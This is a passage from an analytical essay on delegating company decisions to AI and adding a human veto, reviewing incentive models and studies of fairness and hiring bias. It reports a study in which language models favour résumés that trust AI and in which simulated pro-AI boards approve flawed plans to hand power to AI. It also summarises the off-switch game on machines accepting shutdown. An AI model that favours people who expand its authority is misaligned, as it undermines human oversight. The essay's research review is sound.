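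None of this tests the idea that a leader inspires people by sharing their risks. A proper test would compare companies whose employees know that an AI system sets the strategy with similar companies where a person sets it. Until somebody makes that comparison, the leadership argument is a plausible reason to expect employees to put in somewhat less effort when strategy is delegated to AI, but it provides no estimate of how much less.

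### Why managers might stop finding things out

Athey and colleagues derive the other prediction from self-interest alone, without assuming that people dislike machines. Their model compares a human manager with an AI system as the final decision-maker.

The manager gets a benefit of b if his own favourite project goes ahead. If the owner's favourite goes ahead instead, he gets βb, where β is more than 0 and at most 1. As before, he learns what the projects are worth with probability e, and the system does with probability E. His effort costs him g(e). If he has the final say, he can expect

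e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e)

The middle part is what the system's choice brings him when he has no answer of his own. If the system has the final say, he can expect

E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e)

Now his knowledge matters only when the system has found nothing.

The manager will keep working until the burden of a little more effort equals the benefit to him. A small increase in e gains him (1 − Eβ)b per unit if he has the final say, but only (1 − E)b if the system has it. The second amount can't be larger, because β is at most 1. Athey and colleagues write that a manager without authority is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". The temptation grows as the system improves. Even a manager who has the final say works less hard when the system is good.

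To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose b and B are both 1, so that each side gets 1 from its own favourite project, and that α is 0.8 and β is 0.5. The manager's favourite brings the owner 80% of the best available profit, while the owner's favourite brings the manager half of the most he could get. If effort costs e²/2, the manager chooses an effort of 1 − E/2 when he has the final say and 1 − E when the system has it.

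For a system that finds the answer six times in ten, his effort is 0.7 with the final say and 0.4 without it. The company can therefore expect to earn:

- With the manager in charge: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.740
- With the system in charge: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728

The table repeats the calculation for better systems, and for a company that has no system at all.

| System's reliability (E) | Effort if the manager decides | Company earns | Effort if the system decides | Company earns |
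|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 1.00 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

A company that has a system should leave the final say with the manager until E reaches two-thirds, then give it to the system. But until E reaches three-quarters, the company would do better with no system at all, because a manager who has no system to rely on finds out everything himself.

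The case for having no system is fragile because it depends on a manager so keen that he never fails when he works alone. If b were 0.8 instead of 1, he would succeed in 80% of cases and the company would earn 0.64 without a system. Adding a system that finds the answer 60% of the time would raise this to about 0.71 with the manager in charge and 0.70 with the system in charge.

Athey and colleagues also give a simplified test for effort costs of this kind, which implies that the system should always make the final decision. The test does not appear to follow from their payoff equations. It seems to invert the ratio of the two effort levels, and the result for E = 0.6 contradicts the test.

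At the manufacturer, the manager in the model could be the head of production. He can't learn from the order book which customers would accept goods from another plant, or whether the council might reduce the rent. To find out, he has to visit people, make calls and use up favours. If his answer counts only when the system has none, he has less reason to make the effort.

Yet the last row of the table counts against the critics. A manager without the final say looks into only one case in ten, but the company still earns more than it would if he had it. If the figures are right, he does lose motivation, but the owners needn't mind. The critics therefore need to base their objection on something the calculation leaves out.

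The best candidate is that the system may depend on what people find out. It can't take account of the council's offer unless somebody hears about it and enters it in the records. If managers stop asking, E may fall. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would reduce the company's earnings from 0.908 to 0.772, which is less than it would earn with no system. By then it might also be too late to go back, because the managers would have lost touch with the people who used to inform them. Athey and colleagues leave the connection between training data and people's incentives to future work.

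The formulas also assume that the system's failures are unrelated to the manager's. The head of production's effort is worth more than the table shows if he tends to know what the records lack, and less if he mostly reads the same reports as the system.

An unpleasant implication of the model is that when the manager keeps the final say, the owners may gain from a system whose suggestions he dislikes, because he will work harder to avoid having to accept them. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". They assume that the manager never resigns, which seems optimistic if he discovers that the owners chose the system for this reason.

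### Whether a veto restores motivation

In the model, a veto's effect on the manager's effort depends on whether he can only stop the system's decision or can also replace it. If he can only stop it, using the veto means that no project goes ahead. The owner's favourite project is worth half as much to him as his own, which is still better than nothing, so he never uses the veto. His effort stays at 1 − E, the same as without a veto.

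If he can replace the system's choice with his own, his knowledge is worth as much to him as if he had the final say, and his effort rises to 1 − E/2. With a system that finds the answer nine times in ten (E = 0.9), his effort rises from 0.1 to 0.55. But his preferences then affect the decision again, along with his knowledge, and on these figures the company would earn 0.845 instead of 0.908.

A plant closure differs from the projects in the model because some people would much rather that nothing happened. That preference doesn't necessarily make them study the case, since a director who would stop every closure, or none, has no need to read the file. The right to stop a closure gives a director a reason to study it only if her decision depends on what she might find. This right would therefore motivate directors most if the system sometimes made serious mistakes that a careful reader could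 catch. The basic model assumes there are no such mistakes, but a real company can't rule them out.

In the most relevant experiment, Frank Ma of the University of Auckland and two colleagues at the University of Western Australia gave 161 people a series of online tasks. According to HRD's *AI made better with a human touch*, participants could use an AI tool's output or override it and rely on intuition they had developed over repeated trials. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) reports that people who could overrule the AI early on became more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks. Delaying this authority harmed motivation. People learned faster if they also had incentive pay, which Ma thinks made them try harder to get the final decision right.

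The university's announcement gives no figures for the size of these effects. The experiment compared early authority with delayed authority, so it can't establish that a veto is better for motivation than no veto. The results do fit the prediction that people learn more when they can act on what they know.

Ma's own example is a bank employee who notices something in a mortgage application that the AI missed. The employee handles many applications and so has many chances to learn when to disagree. Closures are too rare to give the manufacturer's directors such practice, but the company could let them overrule the system on smaller decisions first, such as dropping a supplier or moving a production line.

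Even then, their early impressions might last too long. In *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, participants made predictions with AI advice. Those who were fully free to decide how much weight to give the advice tended to stay close to their initial weighting. A director who decides in her first year that the system is usually right might likewise trust it for years without reassessing it.

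A veto is also unlikely to motivate people who don't hold it. In the studies by Granulo and Caprioli, involving a human manager did not restore the willingness to help, and most employees would seldom see a director use her veto. Plant managers know the most about their plants, but the veto belongs to the board, so they have a reason to keep finding things out only if they expect a director to listen. The company could make this more likely by requiring the directors to hear the plant manager before the deadline for stopping a closure, and to answer his objections.

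## Would people accept decisions made by AI?

The manufacturer's directors can give the AI system the final say over closures, but they can't make people believe it should have that power. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decider has the right to decide for them, whether or not it does. Without that belief, employees may resign, strike or delay carrying out decisions, and managers may refuse to introduce the system.

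Even software engineers can object to letting algorithms make decisions. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) describe a department at Google that proposed using algorithms to decide on hiring and promotion. Management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected them. The department's head concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions".

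### Fairness and trust

Much of the later research builds on a 2016 experiment reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018). Each of the 228 American participants read about one decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. The decision was about a factory maintenance job, a barista's shift, the shortlist for an engineering post, or the evaluation of a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to decide well.

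Whether a manager or an algorithm decided made no significant difference for the maintenance job and the shift. For the shortlist and the evaluation, participants thought the algorithm much less fair and trusted it much less. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust in the evaluation was 5.0 with a manager and 2.5 with an algorithm. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer in these two cases because it has no favourites. But participants wrote that it couldn't interpret tone of voice, or would miss good candidates whose CVs lacked the right keywords. They were more generous to the manager, often assuming that anyone in that position must be qualified.

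Newman and colleagues suspected that people feel an algorithm reduces them to numbers. In their first experiment, 199 online participants read about a company that was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. Either managers or an algorithm chose whom. Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the managers, and the gap did not differ significantly between promotions and layoffs. They believed the algorithm took more factors into account than the managers did (7.5 on average, compared with 6.0). But they thought it gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and potential, and this helped explain the lower ratings.

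The researchers then surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Some read that a human-resources team would run it, and others that an algorithm would. In another study, 197 students judged a performance-review system. The table compares the fairness ratings. Its last column divides each gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. Lee's two values in that column are rough conversions from her test statistics.

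| Study and decision | Human decider | Algorithm | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: maintenance job | 6.2 | 5.9 | Not significant |
| Lee: shift | 4.0 | 3.6 | Not significant |
| Lee: shortlist | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Lee: evaluation | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Newman and colleagues: promotions or layoffs | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.50 |
| Newman and colleagues: performance reviews | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
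| Newman and colleagues: university employees | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.11 |

The gap is smallest among the people whose situation was most realistic. If you picked one university employee from each group at random, the one who had read about the human team would give the higher rating about 53% of the time, barely above chance. In Lee's call-centre case the figure would be about 95%. The employees' gap may be small because they rated the human team below the middle of the scale too. Only about 16% of the staff responded to the survey, so respondents may not be typical.

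What the process measured mattered slightly more to these employees than who ran it. They rated the process 0.18 standard deviations less fair when it emphasised hours worked and profitability rather than leadership and attitude. An algorithm that considered leadership and attitude was still rated slightly below a team that considered the same things. The manufacturer could therefore improve its system's ratings by having it consider more than the accounts, but this probably wouldn't raise them to a team's level.

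Managers also accept AI more readily for some kinds of decision than for others. *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,025 participants in total. Managers saw more risk in using AI for human resources than for finance or marketing, and were less willing to invest in AI for human resources. If this pattern holds, the manufacturer would meet more resistance to its system choosing the next chief executive than to its choosing a supplier. Closing a plant is harder to classify, because the directors may see it as a financial decision while the people who work there see it as a decision about them.

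### Preferring a person because it is a person

Some of this resistance might disappear if AI systems became better judges of people. Two studies suggest that some of it would remain.

McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, compared reactions to a moral decision in an organisation when the leader was an algorithm, a person, or a person described as humble. Participants thought the algorithm's decision was less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than either human leader's, so they were less willing to accept it and thought worse of the organisation. The humble leader did not do significantly better than the human leader whose character was not described. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, not because they have particular moral values.

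That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment averaged fewer than 60 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from humility. It also tested only one virtue, and participants may have assumed that an ordinary leader has decent values unless told otherwise. A comparison with a human leader known to be callous would show whether being human is enough.

*AI Leadership*, a paper presented at a 2025 conference on information systems, describes two online experiments, with 304 and 301 participants, on decisions in critical leadership situations. Leaders preferred the decisions generative AI had produced when they didn't know where the decisions came from, but favoured the human leaders once they knew.

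If these results hold up, part of the objection is to who decides, and better decisions will not remove it. Even if the manufacturer improved its system until the directors preferred its closure plans in a blind comparison, they might still object to letting it close a plant. This can be reasonable, because a director who learns that a person wrote a plan also learns something the text can't show, that somebody can explain it, revise it and answer for it. Preferring a plan on paper also doesn't prove that it is better, because language models are good at writing plans that sound convincing.

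A company could exploit the finding by not telling people which decisions the system made. People would probably accept more of those decisions, but only because they lacked a fact they consider important. Some laws, including California's new rules on dismissal, also give workers a right to know. If employees learned after a closure that the system had made the decision, they would have good reason to distrust whatever the directors told them next.

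*Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, a dissertation by Gordon (2026), suggests that a leader's behaviour may matter more than knowing that the leader is an AI. American undergraduates imagined working at a marketing company under a human, an AI or a human supported by AI. The leader was either open or secretive about decisions. Among 281 students who read a description of their leader, trust on a scale of 1 to 7 averaged 5.0 for the human, 4.7 for the human with AI and 4.3 for the AI. But the descriptions presented the human as caring and the AI as focused on tasks, so the students weren't reacting only to the kind of leader.

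Gordon therefore repeated the experiment with 420 students who knew only whether the leader was a human, an AI or a human using AI. The differences in trust were no longer statistically significant, although students were still somewhat more satisfied with the human leader than with the AI (4.4 compared with 4.0). Openness had a far larger effect, with trust averaging 4.9 for open leaders and 3.3 for secretive ones.

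The second experiment may understate the preference for a human, because the students' answers suggest that many misremembered which kind of leader they had. Openness was also defined broadly, and included colleagues' reports about the leader as well as the leader's own explanations. Still, the manufacturer's employees might well prefer an AI system whose reasoning they can read to a board that tells them nothing. But openness raised trust in the AI leader by only 1.0 point, compared with about 1.9 points for both the human and the human with AI.

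### How much control people ask for

Research on people who use algorithms, rather than people subject to their decisions, offers a more hopeful answer. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) named the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement in favour of a person's even when the algorithm does better. They found that people choosing between a statistical forecast and a human one are especially likely to avoid the algorithm after seeing it perform, and so seeing it make mistakes. However, in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and pointed out that millions already rely on algorithms to choose films, routes and even partners.

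Dietvorst and his colleagues then looked for a way to overcome the aversion. In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes. Newman and colleagues give the limits as 2%, 5% or 10%.

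This suggests that a little control can make people much more willing to accept an AI's decisions. But the participants held that control themselves, so a veto may not have the same effect on people who don't hold it. At the manufacturer, the directors would hold the veto, while the machinist whose plant is closing would have no more control than before.

Newman and colleagues tested how fair people think a process is when somebody else can adjust its results. They described four ways of setting annual bonuses to 189 online participants: an algorithm alone, an algorithm whose figures the human-resources team could move up or down by 10%, a team that could consult an algorithm, and a team alone. Participants rated the two processes led by an algorithm as less fair than the two led by people, by about half a standard deviation. Newman and colleagues conclude that people still see the process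 as the algorithm's when humans can make small adjustments. But they report no direct comparison between the algorithm with and without the adjustment, so the adjustment may have helped somewhat.

A veto is more powerful than a 10% adjustment because a director can reject the whole decision. But in both cases, the system decides first and a person reacts. If people dislike that order, a veto will reassure the directors more than it reassures the workforce.

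*Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets et al., 2021) found that managers' acceptance rose as people were given more weight in the decision, up to about 70%, and then levelled off. Managers wanted people to have more say than the machine but saw little benefit in excluding it.

The preferred split between human and AI judgement may be changing. *Trust and AI weight* (2025) describes two surveys of MBA students in southern China, more than half of whom were managers. On average, 111 students gave AI 42% of the weight in recruitment decisions, and 210 others gave it 49% in performance evaluations. Lee's participants had trusted an algorithm much less than a manager for both kinds of decision. But before answering, the students read an example that gave the person and the AI 50% each, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle.

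Students who trusted AI more also gave it more weight, with a correlation of about 0.55 in both surveys. The surveys measured trust and weight at the same time, so they can't establish that trust was the cause. One of the trust questions was how likely the students were to accept AI's advice, which is close to asking how much weight they would give it.

Dividing the weight between a person and an AI makes sense when a company averages scores, as in the surveys' example of two job candidates, but it is an awkward way to describe a plant closure. Suppose the manufacturer closes a plant whenever the combined score in favour exceeds 50 out of 100. A director who leans against closure gives it 40, and the system gives it 90. If her score carries 70% of the weight, the total is 55 (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90) and the plant closes despite her doubts. Under a veto, her opinion has no fixed weight, because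 it decides the outcome if she stops the closure and has no effect if she stays silent. The company therefore can't use the 70% figure to judge whether managers would be content with a veto.

Gieselmann and colleagues' results suggest that managers' acceptance declines once an AI system carries out decisions without prior human control. Requiring human approval provides that control, while a system with no veto lacks it. A veto falls between the two, because the directors can check the closure but don't have to.

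People sometimes explicitly ask for a human veto. For *Leading by Algorithm*, Juenke, Khosrawi-Rad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 German leaders and held focus groups with employees about systems that would take over some of a leader's tasks. From both, they drew up 13 requirements, including that the system should operate autonomously with a human veto. Others included fairness, transparency, privacy, avatars and playfulness. This is the most direct support for combining AI decisions with a human veto, but people who insist on a veto may still reject a system that has one. It is also easier to accept a system that assigns tasks than one that can close the plant.

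Leaders seem most reluctant to give up some of their conversations with employees. In four preregistered studies with 2,507 participants, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026, *Delegating (or not) to machines*) found that leaders were reluctant to have an AI assistant talk to employees on their behalf, mainly because they felt a leader should show care. They were less reluctant to use a human assistant, and most reluctant to use an AI when the subject was sensitive. The manufacturer's directors might therefore let the system choose the plant but insist on breaking the news themselves. Employees could easily assume that the directors had made the choice, unless the directors said otherwise.

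### Changing attitudes and false reassurance

Almost all of these studies asked people to react to a description, and their jobs did not depend on the outcome. People can react differently to a real decision-maker. In the Minecraft experiment, people who worked for a rule-based AI program felt as fairly treated as those with a human manager, despite much lower pay. Based on Lee's ratings, we would have expected them to complain.

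Attitudes may also change as AI becomes more familiar. Lee's participants were told that an algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows, and their complaint about keywords applies less to a modern language model. In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated algorithms choosing whom to promote or lay off as much less typical than managers doing so (38 versus 67 out of 100). Those who found the process more typical also tended to find it fairer. The Chinese students who knew more about AI gave it more weight, although this may be because people who like AI make more effort to learn about it.

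Familiarity could just as well reduce acceptance, because people who use a system for longer see more of its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A single closure that everybody later regarded as a blunder might undo years of growing acceptance, especially since a company makes too few such decisions for the good ones to outweigh it in people's memory.

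Even lasting acceptance would not prove that an AI system has a right to decide. If the system closed one of a company's six plants and put everybody there out of work, employees at the other five might readily accept the decision. Their approval would make the closure easier to carry out, but it wouldn't settle what the company owes the people who lost their jobs.

The finding that people are satisfied with very little control is troubling for the same reason. A company could win acceptance with a veto that hardly ever changes anything. Suppose 70% of the manufacturer's employees say they would accept the system's decisions because the directors can stop them. If the directors have only three days, a two-page summary and no access to the data, the veto that reassured these employees is barely a safeguard.

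The company could test how well founded this support is by telling employees how long the directors have to review a decision, what information they see and how often they have stopped one, and then repeating the survey. If support fell from 70% to 40%, much of the original support would have depended on what people imagined the veto to be.

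## Does removing people remove bias?

Defenders of delegation object to a veto because it brings human faults, including bias, back into the system's decisions. Critics reply that AI systems are biased too. Both can be right, because the word has at least three meanings:

1. Unequal treatment of groups. A system choosing the next head of production might rate a woman below a man with the same record.
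2. Systematic error. The system's forecasts might always underestimate orders at older plants, whoever works there.
3. Favour towards the decider's own interests. A director might protect a plant that he once championed.

The AI system has no career to protect, so letting it decide instead of the director keeps his self-interest out of the decision. The system may still treat groups unequally, and its errors may not cancel out.

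### How a system acquires bias from past decisions

The best-known case is a recruitment tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the developers had trained it on ten years of applications to the company, most of them from men. Although nobody had instructed the tool to prefer men, it learned from these applications to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it ignore such words but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other ways to tell men and women apart.

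Leaving race and sex out of the data may not prevent bias, because other facts can carry the same information. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants all played online games designed by the company pymetrics to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics built a model to identify applicants who played similarly to a group of at least 50 of the employer's current staff. If those staff are mostly white and racial groups tend to play differently, such a model could favour white applicants without any record of their race.

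The company tried to remove bias from every model, but its models still produced large racial gaps in some jobs. American regulators may investigate when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the group selected most often and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of jobs failed, and those jobs received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

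Failing this test doesn't prove that a model treated equally suitable people differently. The researchers didn't check whether the games predict performance at work, and they didn't have human recruiters assess the same applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, claims that such tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't show.

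A biased system can still be an improvement on human recruiters, because they set a low standard. In a 2004 American experiment, résumés with typically white names received 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

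### Language models as recruiters

Language models learn from large amounts of internet text rather than from one company's hiring records, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) identifies the stereotypes in this text as the main source of their bias. In a 2024 audit that seemed to confirm this bias, three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. The models scored how closely the text of a résumé matched a job description rather than writing assessments.

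Later tests found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet decide whom to interview. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed here. A company therefore can't predict from history which group its system will disadvantage, and may not find out from a test under artificial conditions.

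Models can also discriminate by opinion. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, took 566 real résumés and had a model write four versions of each one's introduction. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed human oversight, one treated AI as a practical tool, and one didn't mention AI. Seven models chose between versions of the same résumé, and all seven preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one. The margin (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) ranged from 42 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 81 for GPT-4o.

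The margin shrank to between 0.5 and 19 points when the models compared different people, because real differences in qualifications mattered more. An employer that wants its staff to use AI might also have a legitimate reason to care about their attitude to it. But GPT-4o showed similar preferences when it assessed chefs and fitness workers, whose attitude to AI seems to have little bearing on their work.

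The researchers then simulated what might happen if people who trust AI came to dominate a board. GPT-4o played every member of several five-person boards, each with one of the four attitudes. It voted on proposals that were either sound or had a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations. Some proposals would have handed executive decisions to AI agents.

| Attitude of the simulated board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI approved |
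|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Treats AI as a practical tool | 100% | 77.0% | 95% |
| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13% |

Mao and colleagues warn of a loop in which AI recruits people who then give it more authority. This would resemble the third kind of bias, favour towards the decider's own interests, although the model would not need a motive. The loop could also benefit the company that sells the model.

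So far the loop has been shown only in simulation, and the simulation assumes an important part of it, because the hiring models didn't select these boards. The researchers told the trusting members that AI was the best path forward and the sceptical ones that human oversight was non-negotiable, so the gap between them is unsurprising. The second row is more worrying, because those members had no instruction to favour AI and still approved nearly every flawed plan to delegate to it. But judging by the percentages, the last column covers only 19 different proposals, and real directors may read such proposals more carefully than GPT-4o did.

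### Does a person correct a biased system?

The manufacturer might hope that its directors would notice bias and use their veto. Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, tested something close to this with 76 students of human-resources management. Each student chose a punishment for five fictitious employees, on a scale of 0 (nothing), 1 (a talk), 2 (a written warning), 3 (suspension and an improvement plan) and 4 (dismissal). Forty-five of them saw advice that they believed came from an algorithm trained on over 1,000 real cases. The researchers had written the advice themselves and intended it to be harsher than six professionals thought appropriate.

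| Case | Professionals | Advice | Students without advice | Students with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes late, second time | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Theft of $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| Racism, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.02 | 3.74 |
| Sexual harassment, not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.03 |

Students who received the advice were significantly harsher in every case. The advice explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in severity, and the effect was largest in the harassment case. This is bias in the sense of systematic error, because the advice was meant to be too severe whoever the employee was.

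The results are less damning than the researchers suggest. In the theft and harassment cases, the advice moved students closer to the professionals' recommendations, and in the theft case it matched them exactly. Students also partly resisted the most excessive advice, which was to suspend somebody for being 20 minutes late. They were poor at telling whether the system was too harsh or they were too lenient.

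In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied unequal treatment of racial groups. They gave 528 Americans four minutes to read five applicants' résumés and asked them to choose three to interview. Two applicants were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated AI recommendations and controlled how biased they were.

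For well-paid jobs, participants without advice chose more white than non-white applicants 49% of the time, so they showed almost no bias. That share rose to 90% when the system recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. With the milder bias the researchers had measured in real models, the system favoured white applicants 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. The advice influenced even participants who called it poor.

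These participants had nothing to lose by following the advice, since the applicants were equally good and none of the participants would have to work with the person chosen. Experienced recruiters with something at stake might resist more. But even they couldn't detect the bias from one decision, because each recommended applicant was a reasonable choice and the bias was visible only in the pattern across many decisions. A director who reviews one senior appointment sees a well-qualified candidate and has no reason to object.

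People in both experiments saw the advice but still had to make their own choice. A director with a veto can let the AI's decision stand by doing nothing, so she would probably correct it even less.

### Overrides that add bias

People who depart from a system's advice can introduce bias that the system didn't have. The best evidence comes from judges in Kentucky, who decide whether defendants must pay to leave jail before their trial. The judges could already see whether a simple formula rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating in the spring of 2011, yet judges required no payment in only 32% of those cases. In June, a new law recommended that judges require no payment from any defendant rated low or moderate.

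Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that algorithmic recommendations made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. This is probably because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant reoffends. But judges could still ignore the recommendations, and some did so more than others. In a draft of the paper, Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient treatment between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

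This can happen even if no judge treats anybody differently because of race. Suppose one judge follows 90% of lenient recommendations and another follows 50%. Each hears 100 cases with a lenient recommendation, but 80 of the first judge's defendants are white and 80 of the second's are Black. Together they are lenient to 82 of the 100 white defendants and 58 of the 100 Black defendants. The manufacturer could produce the same result by giving different directors a veto over appointments at different plants.

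Individual judges may also have been biased. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study, apparently an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges more often overrode a moderate score to demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. The racial result does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 version, so it deserves less confidence than the overall effect on leniency. If the result holds, it supports the defenders' case against a veto, and a company that trained its system on such overrides would teach it the same bias.

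These studies' findings are compatible, because a person can accept the system's bias in most cases and add her own in the few where she intervenes.

### Testing one system, and repeating one error

A company can test an AI system for unequal treatment in ways it could never test a board, such as submitting the same candidate's file a thousand times under different names to see whether the ranking changes. This works even for a post that falls vacant once a decade, where real appointments are too few to reveal a pattern. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, which no group of human recruiters could have done. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses the same algorithm, because the results follow directly from its ranking.

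Still, a test finds only the bias somebody thought to look for. The pooled figures from pymetrics didn't show what happened in individual jobs, and swapping names on résumés wouldn't have revealed a preference for people who trust AI. It also wouldn't expose a forecast that always underestimates orders at older plants. To find that kind of error, the company has to compare forecasts with what happened later, which it can't do for a plant that has closed.

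Correcting one bias can also make another worse. When Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore candidates' enthusiasm or scepticism about AI, its preference for candidates who trusted AI over those who didn't mention it fell from 81 points to 4, but its preference for those who didn't mention it over sceptics rose from 13 points to 82. Scoring skills, impact and professionalism separately, and leaving attitude out of the total, had a similar side effect. Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the model's internal representations of race and gender, but a company that rents a model from its developer usually can't do this.

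The main worry about central control is that an uncorrected error spreads. A prejudiced plant manager harms people at one plant, but a biased system could harm them at all six and at every other company that uses it. Among people who applied for four jobs through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each job had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%.

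Some of this difference may reflect applicants who were less suitable for all four jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections at different firms were unrelated. But the experimenters had deliberately made the applications equally attractive, which removes the main reason for employers to agree on whom to reject. So the comparison can't establish how much of the repeated rejection was due to employers sharing a vendor.

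Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, and the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. This is a good answer for hiring but not for plant closures, because the number of closures isn't fixed. If six manufacturers relied on a system that underestimated demand for the same product, all six might close plants, whereas six boards would be more likely to make different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms hold more information than one of similar quality. They add that a single system could combine them all, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one.

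Public anger might normally push a company to correct its system. But in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that participants who read about hiring that discriminated against women were less outraged if an algorithm had done it than if a person had, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm was motivated by prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company liable.

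The women lose the same jobs either way. A candidate who blames her rejection on a software quirk is also less likely to complain, and complaints are one way a company learns that something is wrong. The manufacturer would therefore need someone to run the tests and report the results separately for each kind of job and each plant, and that person would need to be independent of both the system's developer and the directors who chose it.

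## Does a human veto improve decisions?

People who can overrule an AI system sometimes correct its mistakes and sometimes add their own, as some of the Kentucky judges seem to have done. A veto improves a company's decisions only if the corrections are worth more than the added mistakes.

### The off-switch game

The clearest theoretical case for a veto comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper on when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is built to serve a human's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

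Suppose the human is rational and stops a plan whenever it would make her worse off, and only then. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, because her choice shows whether the plan is good for her, which the robot did not know for certain. This holds even when the robot is highly confident in its plan, although the benefit of waiting is then smaller.

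The same reasoning supports giving the manufacturer's directors a veto. In an invented example, closing a plant has a 70% chance of making the company $10 million and a 30% chance of costing it $20 million, and the system can't tell which will happen.

| Who decides | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | $1 million |
| A director who is always right | 0.7 × 10 | $7 million |
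| A director who is wrong 30% of the time | 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 | $3.1 million |
| A director who tosses a coin | 0.5 × 1 | $0.5 million |

A director who is wrong 30% of the time still triples the average result. The company would do better without her only if she were wrong more than 46% of the time.

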